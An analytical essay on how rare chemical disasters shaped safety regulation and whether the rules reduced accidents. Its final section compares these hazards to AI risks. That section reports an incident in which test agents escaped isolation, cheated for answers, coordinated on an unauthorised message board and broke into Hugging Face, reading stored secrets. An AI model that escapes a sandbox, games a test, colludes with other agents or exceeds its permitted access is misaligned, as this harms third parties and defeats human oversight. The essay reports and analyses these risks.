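Disasters are rare, so regulators have few of them from which to judge the risk. Suppose a country has 500 hazardous plants, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident in any year. Over ten years they run for a total of 5,000 plant-years. If accidents at different plants are independent, the chance that none occurs is:

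0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.61

The country has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through the decade without a catastrophe. If it does, its officials could truthfully tell Parliament that no such accident had happened in ten years, but that record would be weak evidence of how great the danger is.

The same calculation with other risks shows how little:

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe at each plant | Chance of ten clean years at 500 plants |
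|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% |

Ten years without a catastrophe at 500 plants is good evidence that the annual risk per plant is below 1 in 1,000. It hardly helps officials decide between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, because ten years without a catastrophe are likely in both cases. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 plant-years without a catastrophe, which would take 500 plants sixty years.

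The calculation also assumes that the plants do not change. In 1921, a BASF fertiliser works at Oppau, beside the Rhine in Germany, stored a mixture of ammonium nitrate, which can explode, and ammonium sulphate, which is inert. The mixture set hard in the silo, so workers broke it up with small explosive charges. According to *Oppau 1921* (Hörcher, 2016), they had done this about 20,000 times without a notable incident.

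BASF had relied on tests of the mixture as well as on experience. The tests suggested that the fertiliser could explode only if it contained more than about 55 per cent nitrate, and the company regularly checked that it contained about 50 per cent. But at the beginning of 1921 BASF switched completely to drying the fertiliser by a new spraying method. The sprayed product was finer, lighter and drier, and dust richer in nitrate settled at the edge of the silo. The routine checks missed this dust because they used average samples.

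On 21 September 1921 the silo exploded. Hörcher, who works for BASF, notes that this was only the second blasting operation since the change. If all the blasts had been alike, 20,000 successes would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of disaster was below about 1 in 6,700 per blast. But the record was for a different product, so that estimate did not apply to the new one.

The rarity of major accidents explains why statistics could not prove the case for regulation, but it hardly justifies having no evidence, because smaller accidents are more frequent and can show how a large one might happen. The small MIC leaks at Union Carbide's West Virginia plant are an example. Britain also licensed nuclear reactors without waiting for enough reactor accidents to calculate a rate, so legislators can act on an engineering argument when they choose to.

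### Unheeded warnings and focusing events

The British sociologist Barry Turner read 84 official reports on British accidents for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that most disasters had an "incubation period", sometimes lasting years, when warning signs that contradicted people's beliefs about what was dangerous built up and no one acted on them.

Turner identified several reasons why organisations overlook warnings. Their members share assumptions that make a warning look unimportant. They dismiss complaints from outsiders because they assume outsiders do not understand the work. Different people hold different pieces of the information and never put them together. A smaller, more visible problem may also take up everyone's attention.

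Bhopal fits this account closely. Nobody acted on warnings from the union or from Keswani, and engineers in America and operators in India knew different things about the danger in the MIC tanks. Oppau fits too, because everyone there assumed that only the proportion of nitrate mattered. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, slips and falls distracted managers from the greater danger of an explosion.

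Inquiries into disasters usually find warnings that people ignored, as Turner's account predicts. This is weak support for his account, because an inspector could probably find similar warnings at plants that never have a disaster. The many MIC leaks in West Virginia, for example, were not followed by a disaster like Bhopal. Measuring how much a warning raises the risk would require counting warnings at safe plants too, but Turner read only accident reports.

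His theory also concerns organisations that run hazardous activities, not parliaments. It can explain why warnings at a factory never reached a minister, but the Robens committee had warned the British government in writing.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a law becomes likely when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable. A disaster can make people recognise a problem, and Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event. Without a workable proposal and a favourable political mood, attention fades and little changes.

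Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined it as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or likely to reveal a greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that such events had more political effect when an organised group of experts or campaigners already wanted a change.

Seveso fits both accounts, because a British proposal already existed and Europe had a growing environmental movement. The theory explains the timing less well, since the directive came six years after the accident.

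The theory of focusing events also becomes circular if researchers apply the term only to disasters that were followed by a law, because no case could then disprove it. Birkland's definition avoids this problem because it depends on the disaster, not its results. By that definition, the explosions that killed hundreds of people in the first half of the twentieth century were also focusing events.

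### Four disasters that killed hundreds

The Oppau explosion was the worst accident the chemical industry had ever had. *A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster* (Kristensen, 2016) gives the official total of 559 dead and missing and 1,977 injured. Hörcher gives 507 dead and notes that the sources differ. The explosion left a crater 165 metres long and destroyed more than a thousand buildings in the town.

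The Bavarian parliament set up a commission that same afternoon, and the national parliament set up another a week later. The experts they consulted included some of Germany's best-known explosives chemists. They concluded that the new drying process was probably to blame, and that specialists had generally not known that a substance's physical form could affect how easily it explodes.

This partly excuses BASF, though Kristensen finds it hard to understand why the company used explosives at all on a material that became dangerous with only slightly more nitrate. There had also been a warning in July 1921, when workers at Kriewald, in Upper Silesia, blasted a hardened load of ammonium nitrate on railway wagons and it exploded.

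The German authorities banned the use of explosives to loosen fertiliser. BASF's *1921 / Explosion in Oppau* adds that the company stopped making the mixture until 1940, when it used a modified process. Germany did not introduce general rules for plants with large stocks of dangerous substances.

The deadliest industrial accident in American history also involved ammonium nitrate. On 16 April 1947 a fire broke out on the *Grandcamp*, a French ship loading fertiliser at Texas City. The captain tried to smother it with steam, which does not work because ammonium nitrate supplies its own oxygen. About 500 people gathered to watch, believing they were at a safe distance. The cargo of more than 2,000 tonnes exploded at 9.12 a.m., and a second ship exploded that night. At least 581 people died.

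American officials disagreed about whether ammonium nitrate fertiliser was dangerous. Army manuals classed ammonium nitrate as a high explosive, while the Department of Agriculture advised farmers that the fertiliser was safe under normal conditions. *Explosions and Fires at the Ports of Texas City and Houston* explains that Houston's port authority had banned loading ammonium nitrate, but the Coast Guard allowed it at Texas City because its regulations listed the chemical as a "dangerous cargo" rather than an explosive.

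The official response dealt mainly with ships. The Coast Guard's investigators recommended revising the rules on carrying dangerous goods (Marine Link's *This Day in History*, 2019). The National Research Council then advised the Coast Guard on storing and transporting ammonium nitrate, as part of an effort to write new regulations. By 1968 the Coast Guard was regulating dangerous cargo on the waterfront, but under port-security law rather than a law on chemical accidents (U.S. Coast Guard, 1968). Federal rules now require a permit to load certain kinds of ammonium nitrate onto a ship (eCFR's *Permit requirements for Division 1.5, ammonium nitrates, and certain ammonium nitrate fertilizers*).

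In 1955, Congress passed a law about the Texas City disaster, but only to compensate the victims. The Supreme Court had ruled two years earlier that they could not sue the government. *The Texas City Disaster, 1947*, Hugh Stephens's history of the explosions, describes how the disaster shocked the nation and held its attention, yet the question of blame was soon dropped except in the lawsuits.

On land, ammonium nitrate stayed largely outside the main accident rules. OSHA considered adding it to its process-safety list in the late 1990s but shelved the idea in 2001, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Preliminary Findings*. Twelve years later, ammonium nitrate exploded at West, Texas. In its final report, the Board described the standards for storing it as a "patchwork", according to The Synergist (2016). EPA told the Board in February 2023 that it intended to consider adding ammonium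 nitrate to its own list, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023), but it has not done so.

BASF had a second disaster on 28 July 1948, at its main works in Ludwigshafen, just south of Oppau. A railway tank wagon of dimethyl ether, a flammable liquefied gas, burst in hot weather. The vapour exploded and killed about 200 people. Ludwigshafen was under French occupation, and West Germany was not founded until the following year, so there was no national parliament to respond.

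West Germany introduced its first general ordinance on major accidents in 1980, 59 years after the explosion at Oppau and 32 years after the one at Ludwigshafen. Those explosions killed more than 700 people, but they seem to have influenced German law less than the accident at Seveso in Italy, which caused no immediate deaths. The Federal Environment Agency cites Seveso as an example of the accidents that led to the ordinance.

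San Juanico is the most recent of these disasters and the hardest to interpret. On 19 November 1984, two weeks before Bhopal, liquefied petroleum gas leaked from a ruptured pipe at a terminal near Mexico City that belonged to Pemex, the state oil company. The gas caught fire and the terminal exploded. *The explosive effect of accidents in the chemical industry* (Brice, 2010) reports more than 500 deaths and as many as 7,000 injuries.

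Mexico passed a general environmental law in 1988 that required operators of highly hazardous activities to study their risks and plan for accidents. In 1990 the government listed the toxic substances the law covered, but it did not list flammable and explosive substances, including the gas that had exploded at San Juanico, until 1992. San Juanico was only one of the reasons for the law. An earthquake in 1985 had also exposed how badly prepared Mexico City was for disasters, and Bhopal had drawn attention to toxic chemicals everywhere.

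| Accident | Immediate deaths | Narrow response | First general rules on major accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppau, 1921 | 500 to 560 | Ban on blasting fertiliser | 1980 |
| Texas City, 1947 | At least 581 | Rules for ammonium nitrate in ports | 1992 |
| Ludwigshafen, 1948 | About 200 | Not clear | 1980 |
| San Juanico, 1984 | More than 500 | Not clear | 1988 to 1992 |
| Seveso, 1976 | None | Local clean-up and health monitoring | 1982 |
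| Bhopal, 1984 | Thousands | Amended factory law | 1989 |

Even after the mass deaths at Oppau and Texas City, officials regulated only the particular practice that had gone wrong, and made no general rules. In the 1970s, Europe had several very different accidents within about two years. Flixborough and Beek were explosions of flammable vapour, while Seveso and Manfredonia were toxic releases. Every site had held or produced a dangerous amount of some substance, but no single piece of equipment was to blame for all the accidents. Several different accidents may therefore have made a general law easier to justify than one disaster with many more deaths.

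The dates of the accidents are another possible explanation. Oppau, Texas City and Ludwigshafen all happened before 1950, when governments had no environment ministries and few independent specialists in chemical safety. San Juanico happened when specific rules for chemical hazards were spreading, and Mexico had some within eight years. These cases are too few to show whether an explosion like Texas City would have led to a general law in 1977.

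### Looking only at disasters that led to laws

The claim that only mass casualties bring regulation seems convincing because people usually test it by starting with a law and looking for the disaster behind it. This method misses disasters that changed little and rules that began without a disaster.

Michalis Christou, then head of the European Commission's office on major accidents, told Brice that ten accidents had particularly shaped the industry and its laws in recent decades. He reasonably chose them for their influence, so they cannot show which disasters lead to laws. Even so, the list does not support the claim about mass death, because only San Juanico and Bhopal killed hundreds of people or more. Seveso, the Sandoz fire and the cyanide spill at Baia Mare killed nobody directly, and the other five each killed between 15 and 31 people.

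A fair test needs four groups of cases:

| | Rules followed | No general rules followed for decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Mass deaths** | Bhopal, San Juanico | Oppau, Texas City, Ludwigshafen |
| **No mass deaths** | Seveso, Sandoz, Baia Mare | Most smaller accidents and near misses |

A historian could probably list most of the chemical accidents that killed hundreds, but nobody has a complete list of the small accidents and near misses. There must be thousands of these, and the share that led to new rules is unknown but almost certainly tiny. Mass death is neither necessary for new rules, as Seveso shows, nor sufficient, as Texas City shows, but a disaster that kills hundreds may still be much more likely to produce a law than a leak that hurts nobody.

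A chemical release at Manfredonia, in Italy, put people in hospital in the same year as Seveso, yet few people outside the country have heard of it. Seveso involved dioxin, which the public already associated with the herbicide used in Vietnam, and photographers could easily reach the evacuated town near Milan. Fear of future harm to people's health probably mattered more than the number of people already hurt.

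Some rules came about without an accident to prompt them. The EU wrote Seveso III mainly because its system for classifying chemicals had changed. But Seveso III revised an existing law, and it would be harder to find a country that wrote its first rules on major accidents for such a routine reason.

### The case for waiting

Legislators are sometimes right to wait, partly because an early rule may be wrong. If the German government had regulated Oppau's fertiliser in 1920, it would probably have limited the proportion of nitrate to about 50 per cent. BASF was already keeping to that limit, and its average samples met it in the weeks before the explosion. A government that had waited for research on the fertiliser's physical form could have written a better rule.

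Safety rules can also leave people worse off. Keeping houses away from a plant can lower land values and stop a town from growing, as the residents of Geleen feared. If a strict rule closes a factory, its workers are certain to lose their jobs, even though the accident the rule was meant to prevent would probably never have happened.

How much to spend on safety depends on a risk that is hard to measure. Take the country with 500 plants again, and suppose a catastrophe kills 500 people. If the risk at each plant is 1 in 10,000 a year, the country should expect an average of 25 deaths a year, although most decades will have none. Suppose new rules would halve the risk, and the country will spend up to $10 million to prevent one death. The rules are then worth up to $250,000 per plant each year. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, they are worth only $25,000. Ten years without a catastrophe are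 likely in both cases, so waiting another decade would probably not show which risk estimate is right.

Governments can also act on false alarms. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped when some of them developed a paralysing illness. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) mostly studies cases where authorities ignored early warnings, but it also examines about 80 in which critics said there had been no real danger. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed these and accepted only four, including swine flu, as needless regulation. This suggests that false alarms are less common than critics believe. It does not establish how common they are, because the alarms critics complained about, like famous disasters, are not a random sample.

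It can also take decades to learn whether an alarm was false. *A moral paradox*, written in the 1990s, described Seveso as a disaster that had not yet produced identifiable disastrous consequences. Supporters of a waste incinerator in Arkansas had already used the Seveso data to argue that its dioxin emissions would be safe. Later studies found more deaths from several diseases among people in the contaminated zones. A government that insisted on seeing the long-term health effects before passing a law would have waited at least twenty years, and might have been wrongly reassured in the meantime.

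The argument for waiting has real force against a rule that prescribes equipment or closes plants, because such a rule is expensive and may address the wrong cause. It is much weaker against a duty to tell the authorities which substances a site holds and in what quantities. Most firms need that information anyway, so reporting it costs little, and the duty is useful even if nobody yet knows how an accident could start. Officials would also need the information to decide on any stricter rule.

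## Have the rules reduced major accidents?

The European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both believe that their rules have made major accidents rarer. Each relies mainly on a database that the rules created, so they can show how the number of accidents has changed since then but have no comparable count from before.

### The European count

Member states report their major accidents to a Commission database called eMARS. The Commission received 26 reports for 1984 to 1988, about five a year, and almost 25 a year for 2005 to 2015. Accidents are very unlikely to have become five times as common. The Community had only ten or twelve members in the 1980s, and governments probably reported more of their accidents as the system became routine.

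The figures after 2000 are easier to compare. The database records an average of 26 major accidents a year for 2000 to 2004 and 22 a year for 2011 to 2015. The number of upper-tier sites grew from 3,278 in 2002 to 5,018 in 2014. The rate therefore fell by more than 40 per cent, from about 8 accidents a year per 1,000 upper-tier sites to about 4.5.

This is probably the best statistical evidence for the directive, but it is weak. Thirteen countries joined the EU between 2004 and 2013, bringing many sites with them. If their authorities reported a smaller share of accidents than those of existing members, the rate would have fallen even if no plant had become safer. The accident count also includes accidents at lower-tier sites, but governments did not report the number of those sites in the early years.

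The European Commission's *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) gives an average of 22 major accidents a year for 2019 to 2022. That matches the average for all 87 events in the database for those years, including 24 near misses. Only 62 of the events were major accidents, or between 15 and 16 a year.

But 62 is probably too low. The database leaves out accidents still under investigation, and governments take on average between six months and two years to report the rest, so the most recent years tend to look the safest. It lists 24 major accidents for 2021 and only 6 for 2022. The previous set of figures had the same problem, with 13, 12 and 11 accidents for its last three years, about half the earlier level.

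The figures for deaths are inconsistent too. The Commission's text gives 40 deaths for 2019 to 2022, but its chart adds up to 24, with none in 2021. An explosion at Leverkusen in Germany killed seven people in July 2021. Adding them would bring the chart's total to 31, still nine fewer than the figure in the text.

These accidents seldom kill people outside the site. The Commission's figures show three such deaths between 2002 and 2022. That is encouraging, because protecting neighbours was one of the directive's main aims, but it is not clear evidence of a change, because the accidents at Flixborough, Beek and Seveso, which preceded the directive, killed nobody outside the site.

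Specialists at the Commission's research centre are less satisfied with progress than the Commission is. Krausmann, Wood and colleagues write in *Technological Risks* that beyond a certain level, "meaningful gains in prevention seem to elude our grasp". They estimate that at least 15 people died at about 10,000 Seveso sites in 2015, or 1.5 per 1,000 sites. They compare this with British and Dutch criteria of one in a million for the yearly risk to an individual.

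The comparison makes the risk look far worse than it is, because many people work at or live near each site. If 100 people were exposed at each one, the average risk to an individual would be 15 in a million, which is 15 times the criterion rather than 1,500 times.

### Six ways to explain the same numbers

Imagine a country with 1,000 hazardous sites, each with a 4 per cent chance of an accident in a year. It has 40 accidents a year on average, and firms report three-quarters of them, so the official count is 30. Some years later the count is 24. Any of these changes could explain the fall:

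| What changed | Sites | Average chance of an accident | Share reported | Reported accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 4% | 75% | 30 |
| New rules make plants safer | 1,000 | 3.2% | 75% | 24 |
| Firms buy better equipment for other reasons | 1,000 | 3.2% | 75% | 24 |
| A fifth of the sites close | 800 | 4% | 75% | 24 |
| The definition of a reportable accident narrows | 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 24 |
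| The most dangerous production moves abroad | 1,000 | 3.2% | 75% | 24 |
| Luck | 1,000 | 4% | 75% | 24 |

Moving production abroad could have this effect without making the dangerous work any safer. Suppose 100 of the original sites are especially dangerous, with a 13 per cent chance of an accident each year, while the other 900 have a 3 per cent chance. If 80 of the dangerous sites send that work abroad and switch to ordinary work, the country would average 32 accidents a year instead of 40, but people in another country would now bear the risk of the work that moved.

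The number of accidents can vary considerably by chance. If the long-run average is 30 a year, chance alone will produce a count of 24 or lower in about one year in six. The EU's multi-year counts also vary by chance. After a four-year period with 62 major accidents, the count for the next four years would have to fall to about 42 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Rules that prevented one accident in five would be well worth having, but comparing two such periods would probably not reveal their effect.

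Even if the number of accidents stays steady, the rules might be preventing a rise, because plants get older and firms use more chemicals.

Some evidence suggests that risk has grown elsewhere. Krausmann and Wood's group counted 29 chemical disasters worldwide from 2012 to 2016. Rich and developing countries had roughly the same number, but the disasters in developing countries killed far more people. Krausmann and colleagues link the growth of hazardous industry there to rising demand, access to raw materials, lower production costs and freer trade. They do not show that companies moved to escape safety rules.

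### Two readings of the American figures

In 2024 the EPA said it believed its Risk Management Program had been effective and that new duties would build on this. Two years later, under a different president, it again said the programme had worked, but gave this as a reason to withdraw most of those duties. Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* quotes an EPA spokesperson as saying that releases "unequivocally declined significantly" between 2014 and 2023. The agency takes this as proof that firms already had successful prevention programmes.

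The decline in accidents doesn't by itself show that the rules caused it. Jeff Ruch of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a campaign group that works with former officials, says EPA has no data connecting the decline to firms' prevention plans. In its February 2026 proposal, EPA partly attributes better prevention to technological advances. The agency is also inconsistent about evidence, because it asks for specific data showing that the 2024 duties reduce accidents but accepts a decline alone as proof that the older duties did.

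The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that sites in the programme still had 335 accidents with off-site effects in those ten years. It adds that the figures end before companies had to comply with the main 2024 duties. The second point is a fair objection to using the figures as evidence against those duties.

By contrast, PEER's own count of accidents reported to the Chemical Safety Board rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. Accidents that killed or injured someone rose from 60 to 89. These numbers do not contradict EPA's, because the two periods overlap for only three years and a company must report a serious accident to the Board even if EPA's programme does not cover the site.

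PEER's figures start in April 2020, so part of the rise may come from companies learning that they have to report accidents. That is a less convincing explanation for the rise of almost half in accidents with casualties, which companies would be less likely to fail to report.

The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, counted 530 accidents at 258 chemical plants in the EPA's records for 2004 to 2013. Of these plants, 159 had one accident each. The other 99 had 371 between them, 70 per cent of the total, and a single plant had 18.

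The association has an interest in blaming a few bad plants instead of the whole industry. Large plants also run more processes, so they have more chances of an accident. Even so, the pattern suggests that inspectors could prevent more accidents by concentrating on plants that have already had several.

Some accidents involve chemicals that the rules don't cover. The Chemical Safety Board studied 167 serious accidents involving reactive chemicals that happened between 1980 and 2001. In more than half, neither EPA's accident rules nor OSHA's process-safety standard covered the substances involved.

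In 2001, researchers at Texas A&M University tried to establish a national baseline for chemical safety. They found that deaths and injuries had fallen over eight years, but could not tell whether output or the workforce had fallen as well. They intended to repeat the assessment every year, but the federal funding ended.

### The Purdue comparison

In a student review from Purdue University, Temme and colleagues make the boldest claim, that "process safety regulation saves lives". They combined accidents investigated in a Purdue course with a list of the largest insurance losses in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries. They then compared the average deaths per accident in each country or region before and after it introduced process-safety rules.

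The only accident in the "before" period of the Indian comparison is Bhopal, with 3,787 deaths, so almost any later group of accidents would look like an improvement.

In the American part of the list, 70 per cent of the deaths before 1992 come from two entries, the Texas City ship explosion of 1947 and Love Canal, a chemical waste dump to which the students attribute 725 deaths. OSHA's standard was not written for ships or old waste dumps. The list also includes the space shuttle *Challenger* in the earlier group and omits the fatal explosions at BP's Texas City refinery and at West, Texas, from the later one.

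The students may also have chosen milder accidents for the later period. Among the American entries that give a number of deaths, 5 of the 28 earlier accidents killed nobody, compared with 21 of the 35 later ones. Accidents may have become less deadly, but people also tend to remember old accidents only if many died, while investigators now also study accidents without deaths.

Europe provides a better comparison, although its list of accidents includes two duplicates, the 1979 explosion of the tanker *Betelgeuse* at Bantry Bay in Ireland and the 2004 explosion at a plastics factory in Glasgow. In the uncorrected list, the average number of deaths per accident falls from about 80 before 1982 to about 8 afterwards. Removing the duplicates, along with the 1921 explosion at Oppau and a munitions explosion during the Second World War, lowers the earlier average to about 17 and leaves the later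 one at about 8.

That smaller fall might be real, but it is based on seven accidents before the directive and 22 after it. Some of the later accidents happened where the directive did not apply, including one at a naval base in Cyprus and one in Turkey. The students acknowledge that their list is incomplete and leans towards American and European accidents, and they found no fall in the number of accidents. Their data are consistent with regulation saving lives but do not establish that it does.

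The review also finds that neither the European safety-report system nor the American system clearly works better. It cites a 2017 study by Prerna Jain and co-authors, who compared data from the United States, Britain, Norway and Australia and reached the same conclusion.

### Changes in what firms and authorities do

There is much better evidence that the rules changed behaviour. In 2014, 12 per cent of Europe's upper-tier sites lacked the required external emergency plan. By 2022, according to the European Commission, the figure was 4 per cent, and some of those cases may have been reporting mistakes. The share of upper-tier sites whose neighbours received safety advice without asking rose from 91 to 96 per cent between the last two reporting periods. Few authorities or companies would have carried out these duties so widely without a law.

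An emergency plan can reduce the harm from an accident, but it doesn't prevent the accident. To show that the rules prevent accidents, researchers would have to link the quality of a firm's hazard analysis or maintenance to its accident record.

Paul Baybutt, whom Krausmann and Wood's group cite, reviewed accidents that the US Chemical Safety Board has investigated since 1998. He found that every accident he reviewed involved some failure to follow established safety practice, which suggests that following the practices would help. But his review, like Barry Turner's study of disaster reports, left out plants that had no accident.

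*Process Safety Management Regulation in the United States*, a 2012 conference paper, calls the American rules "somewhat effective" in reducing the risk of catastrophe, but also short of resources and hard to enforce. Its author helped write the rules, so this faint praise carries more weight than it would from an opponent.

A stronger test needs a comparison group. The study of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, had one because some firms never joined. Finding one is harder for a law that applies to every site above a threshold. Researchers could compare sites just above the threshold with sites just below it, since their hazards should be similar, but governments rarely collect full accident records from the sites below. Some firms also deliberately keep their stocks low to avoid the rules, and they may be more or less careful than other firms.

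South Korean officials give each plant's safety report one of four grades, and more than half get one of the bottom two. If plants with better grades had fewer accidents than similar plants with worse grades, that would be evidence that the quality of the analysis matters. Temme and her co-authors don't report such a comparison, but they cite a study of 130 South Korean accidents which found that small and medium-sized companies were more likely to have serious accidents.

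### Rouen and Leverkusen

On the fiftieth anniversary of the Seveso accident, the Commission cited the accidents at Rouen and Leverkusen and also claimed a "significant reduction of risk" of major accidents in the EU, The Brussels Times reported.

The fire at Rouen broke out before dawn on 26 September 2019 at a plant where the American company Lubrizol made lubricant additives. The plant was an upper-tier site, subject to the full set of duties for that category. About 9,500 tonnes of chemicals burned and black smoke drifted across the city, but nobody died.

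Close to half of the material that burned was in neighbouring warehouses that belonged to another company and were outside the Seveso regime. A regulated site's safety report can therefore miss much of what an accident there might involve. The fire also showed a weakness in public information, because residents waited several days for a list of what had burned.

On 27 July 2021, a tank of liquid waste exploded at the hazardous-waste centre of the Leverkusen chemical park. Investigators concluded that the waste had been too warm and had heated itself until the tank could not relieve the pressure. As at Seveso 45 years earlier, the runaway reaction occurred in a vessel that was not being used for production.

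Unlike ICMESA in 1976, the operator was legally required to identify such hazards. But a waste centre receives mixtures from many different processes, so a safety report for the whole site may contain little about a particular delivery. Someone has to test each mixture and set a safe storage temperature for it.

Neither accident disproves the Commission's claim. Even if the directive had halved the risk at every site, a system with 11,000 sites would still have major accidents every year. But they show how much any assessment of the directive depends on what is counted. Rouen adds nothing to a count of deaths, although it was one of the largest chemical fires in France in recent decades. A count of accidents gives Leverkusen, where seven people died, the same weight as a fire that only damaged property.

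## How closely do AI hazards resemble chemical hazards before Seveso and Bhopal?

Regulators of chemical plants can count accidents, whereas the three hazards that AI specialists describe are known but unrealised. Specialists have evidence for them, but they have not yet caused mass casualties or any other catastrophe. The three hazards are help with making biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks that AI systems carry out themselves, and loss of control over AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser. The evidence for all three hazards comes from trials, tests and incidents with limited harm.

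### Help with biological or chemical weapons

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might help an untrained person do work that used to need a specialist. The research organisation Active Site tested this in a laboratory between June and August 2025. In the study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

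Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices slightly worse or much better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

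This result is the best reason to doubt that AI has made weapons much easier to produce, but it is weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Like a chemical plant's clean record, the result rules out a very large effect but not a smaller one that would still be worrying. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

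In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND published a new analysis of the same trial. One task required participants to choose the right materials on a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that a lack of practical skill had stopped the others.

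Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41 per cent, instead of 21. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The need for practical skill may therefore protect the public less than the trial first suggested. Finding out whether novices would succeed with newer models would require a new laboratory trial.

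AI already makes a larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a set of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

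Other evidence is more reassuring. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither the company's own model nor a competitor's materially helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. But the trial was very small, and Reflection was testing a product it wanted to release. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that Filippa Lentzos of King's College London thinks AI amplifies existing expertise rather than replacing it. If she is right, the more immediate danger comes from organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff.

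There is less evidence on chemical weapons. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reports that a drug-discovery system run in reverse can generate designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, but that many scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. Someone would still have to obtain the ingredients and make the substance before a design could cause harm.

### Large autonomous cyberattacks

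*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. This figure does not measure how much damage those actions could have done, and test runs are not a sample of ordinary use.

The evidence from real systems is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got past that isolation and looked for answers to the test.

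Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that AI agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including login credentials. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, estimates that about 1,200 agents helped each other on an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

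Spain's data protection agency is investigating a report that an AI agent logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists other incidents in which agents entered Australia's Medicare statistics service and altered another organisation's database.

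None of these intrusions is known to have injured anyone. To kill many people, an attack would probably have to disable something like a hospital network or a water supply and keep it disabled while engineers tried to restore it. Stealing test answers doesn't show that agents can do this. The agents at OpenAI also used an exceptional amount of computing power, which few attackers could afford today. But the company expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon.

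### Loss of control over AI agents

The Hugging Face intrusion is also the best evidence for the third hazard, because nobody ordered it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" and names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to it.

- **Cheating.** During training, agents had sometimes received rewards for finding answers by forbidden means, which may have taught them to do it again.
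- **Persistence.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
- **Unauthorised communication.** Agents that were meant to work separately left each other notes and shared what they had found.
- **Borrowed goals.** Agents took on aims that other agents had posted. In one case an agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code, and another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

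Most of the agents already had the answers they were looking for. They continued the attack because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found those answers.

Sceptics can reply that the agents were only trying to score well on the test they were given. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also regained control. Staff began stopping the tests after an alert on 19 July, and the company later isolated the model mainly responsible. On this view, the incident was a badly contained test and provides little evidence about whether agents would resist being shut down.

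An AI agent can harm people without malice, just as a chemical reactor can, but an agent's aims matter for predicting what it will do next. Better tests and training might stop an agent that cheats to get a higher score, but they might not stop one that is trying to avoid human control. Nothing in July showed that the agents were trying to do that. Ajeya Cotra, another of the outside investigators, nevertheless wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

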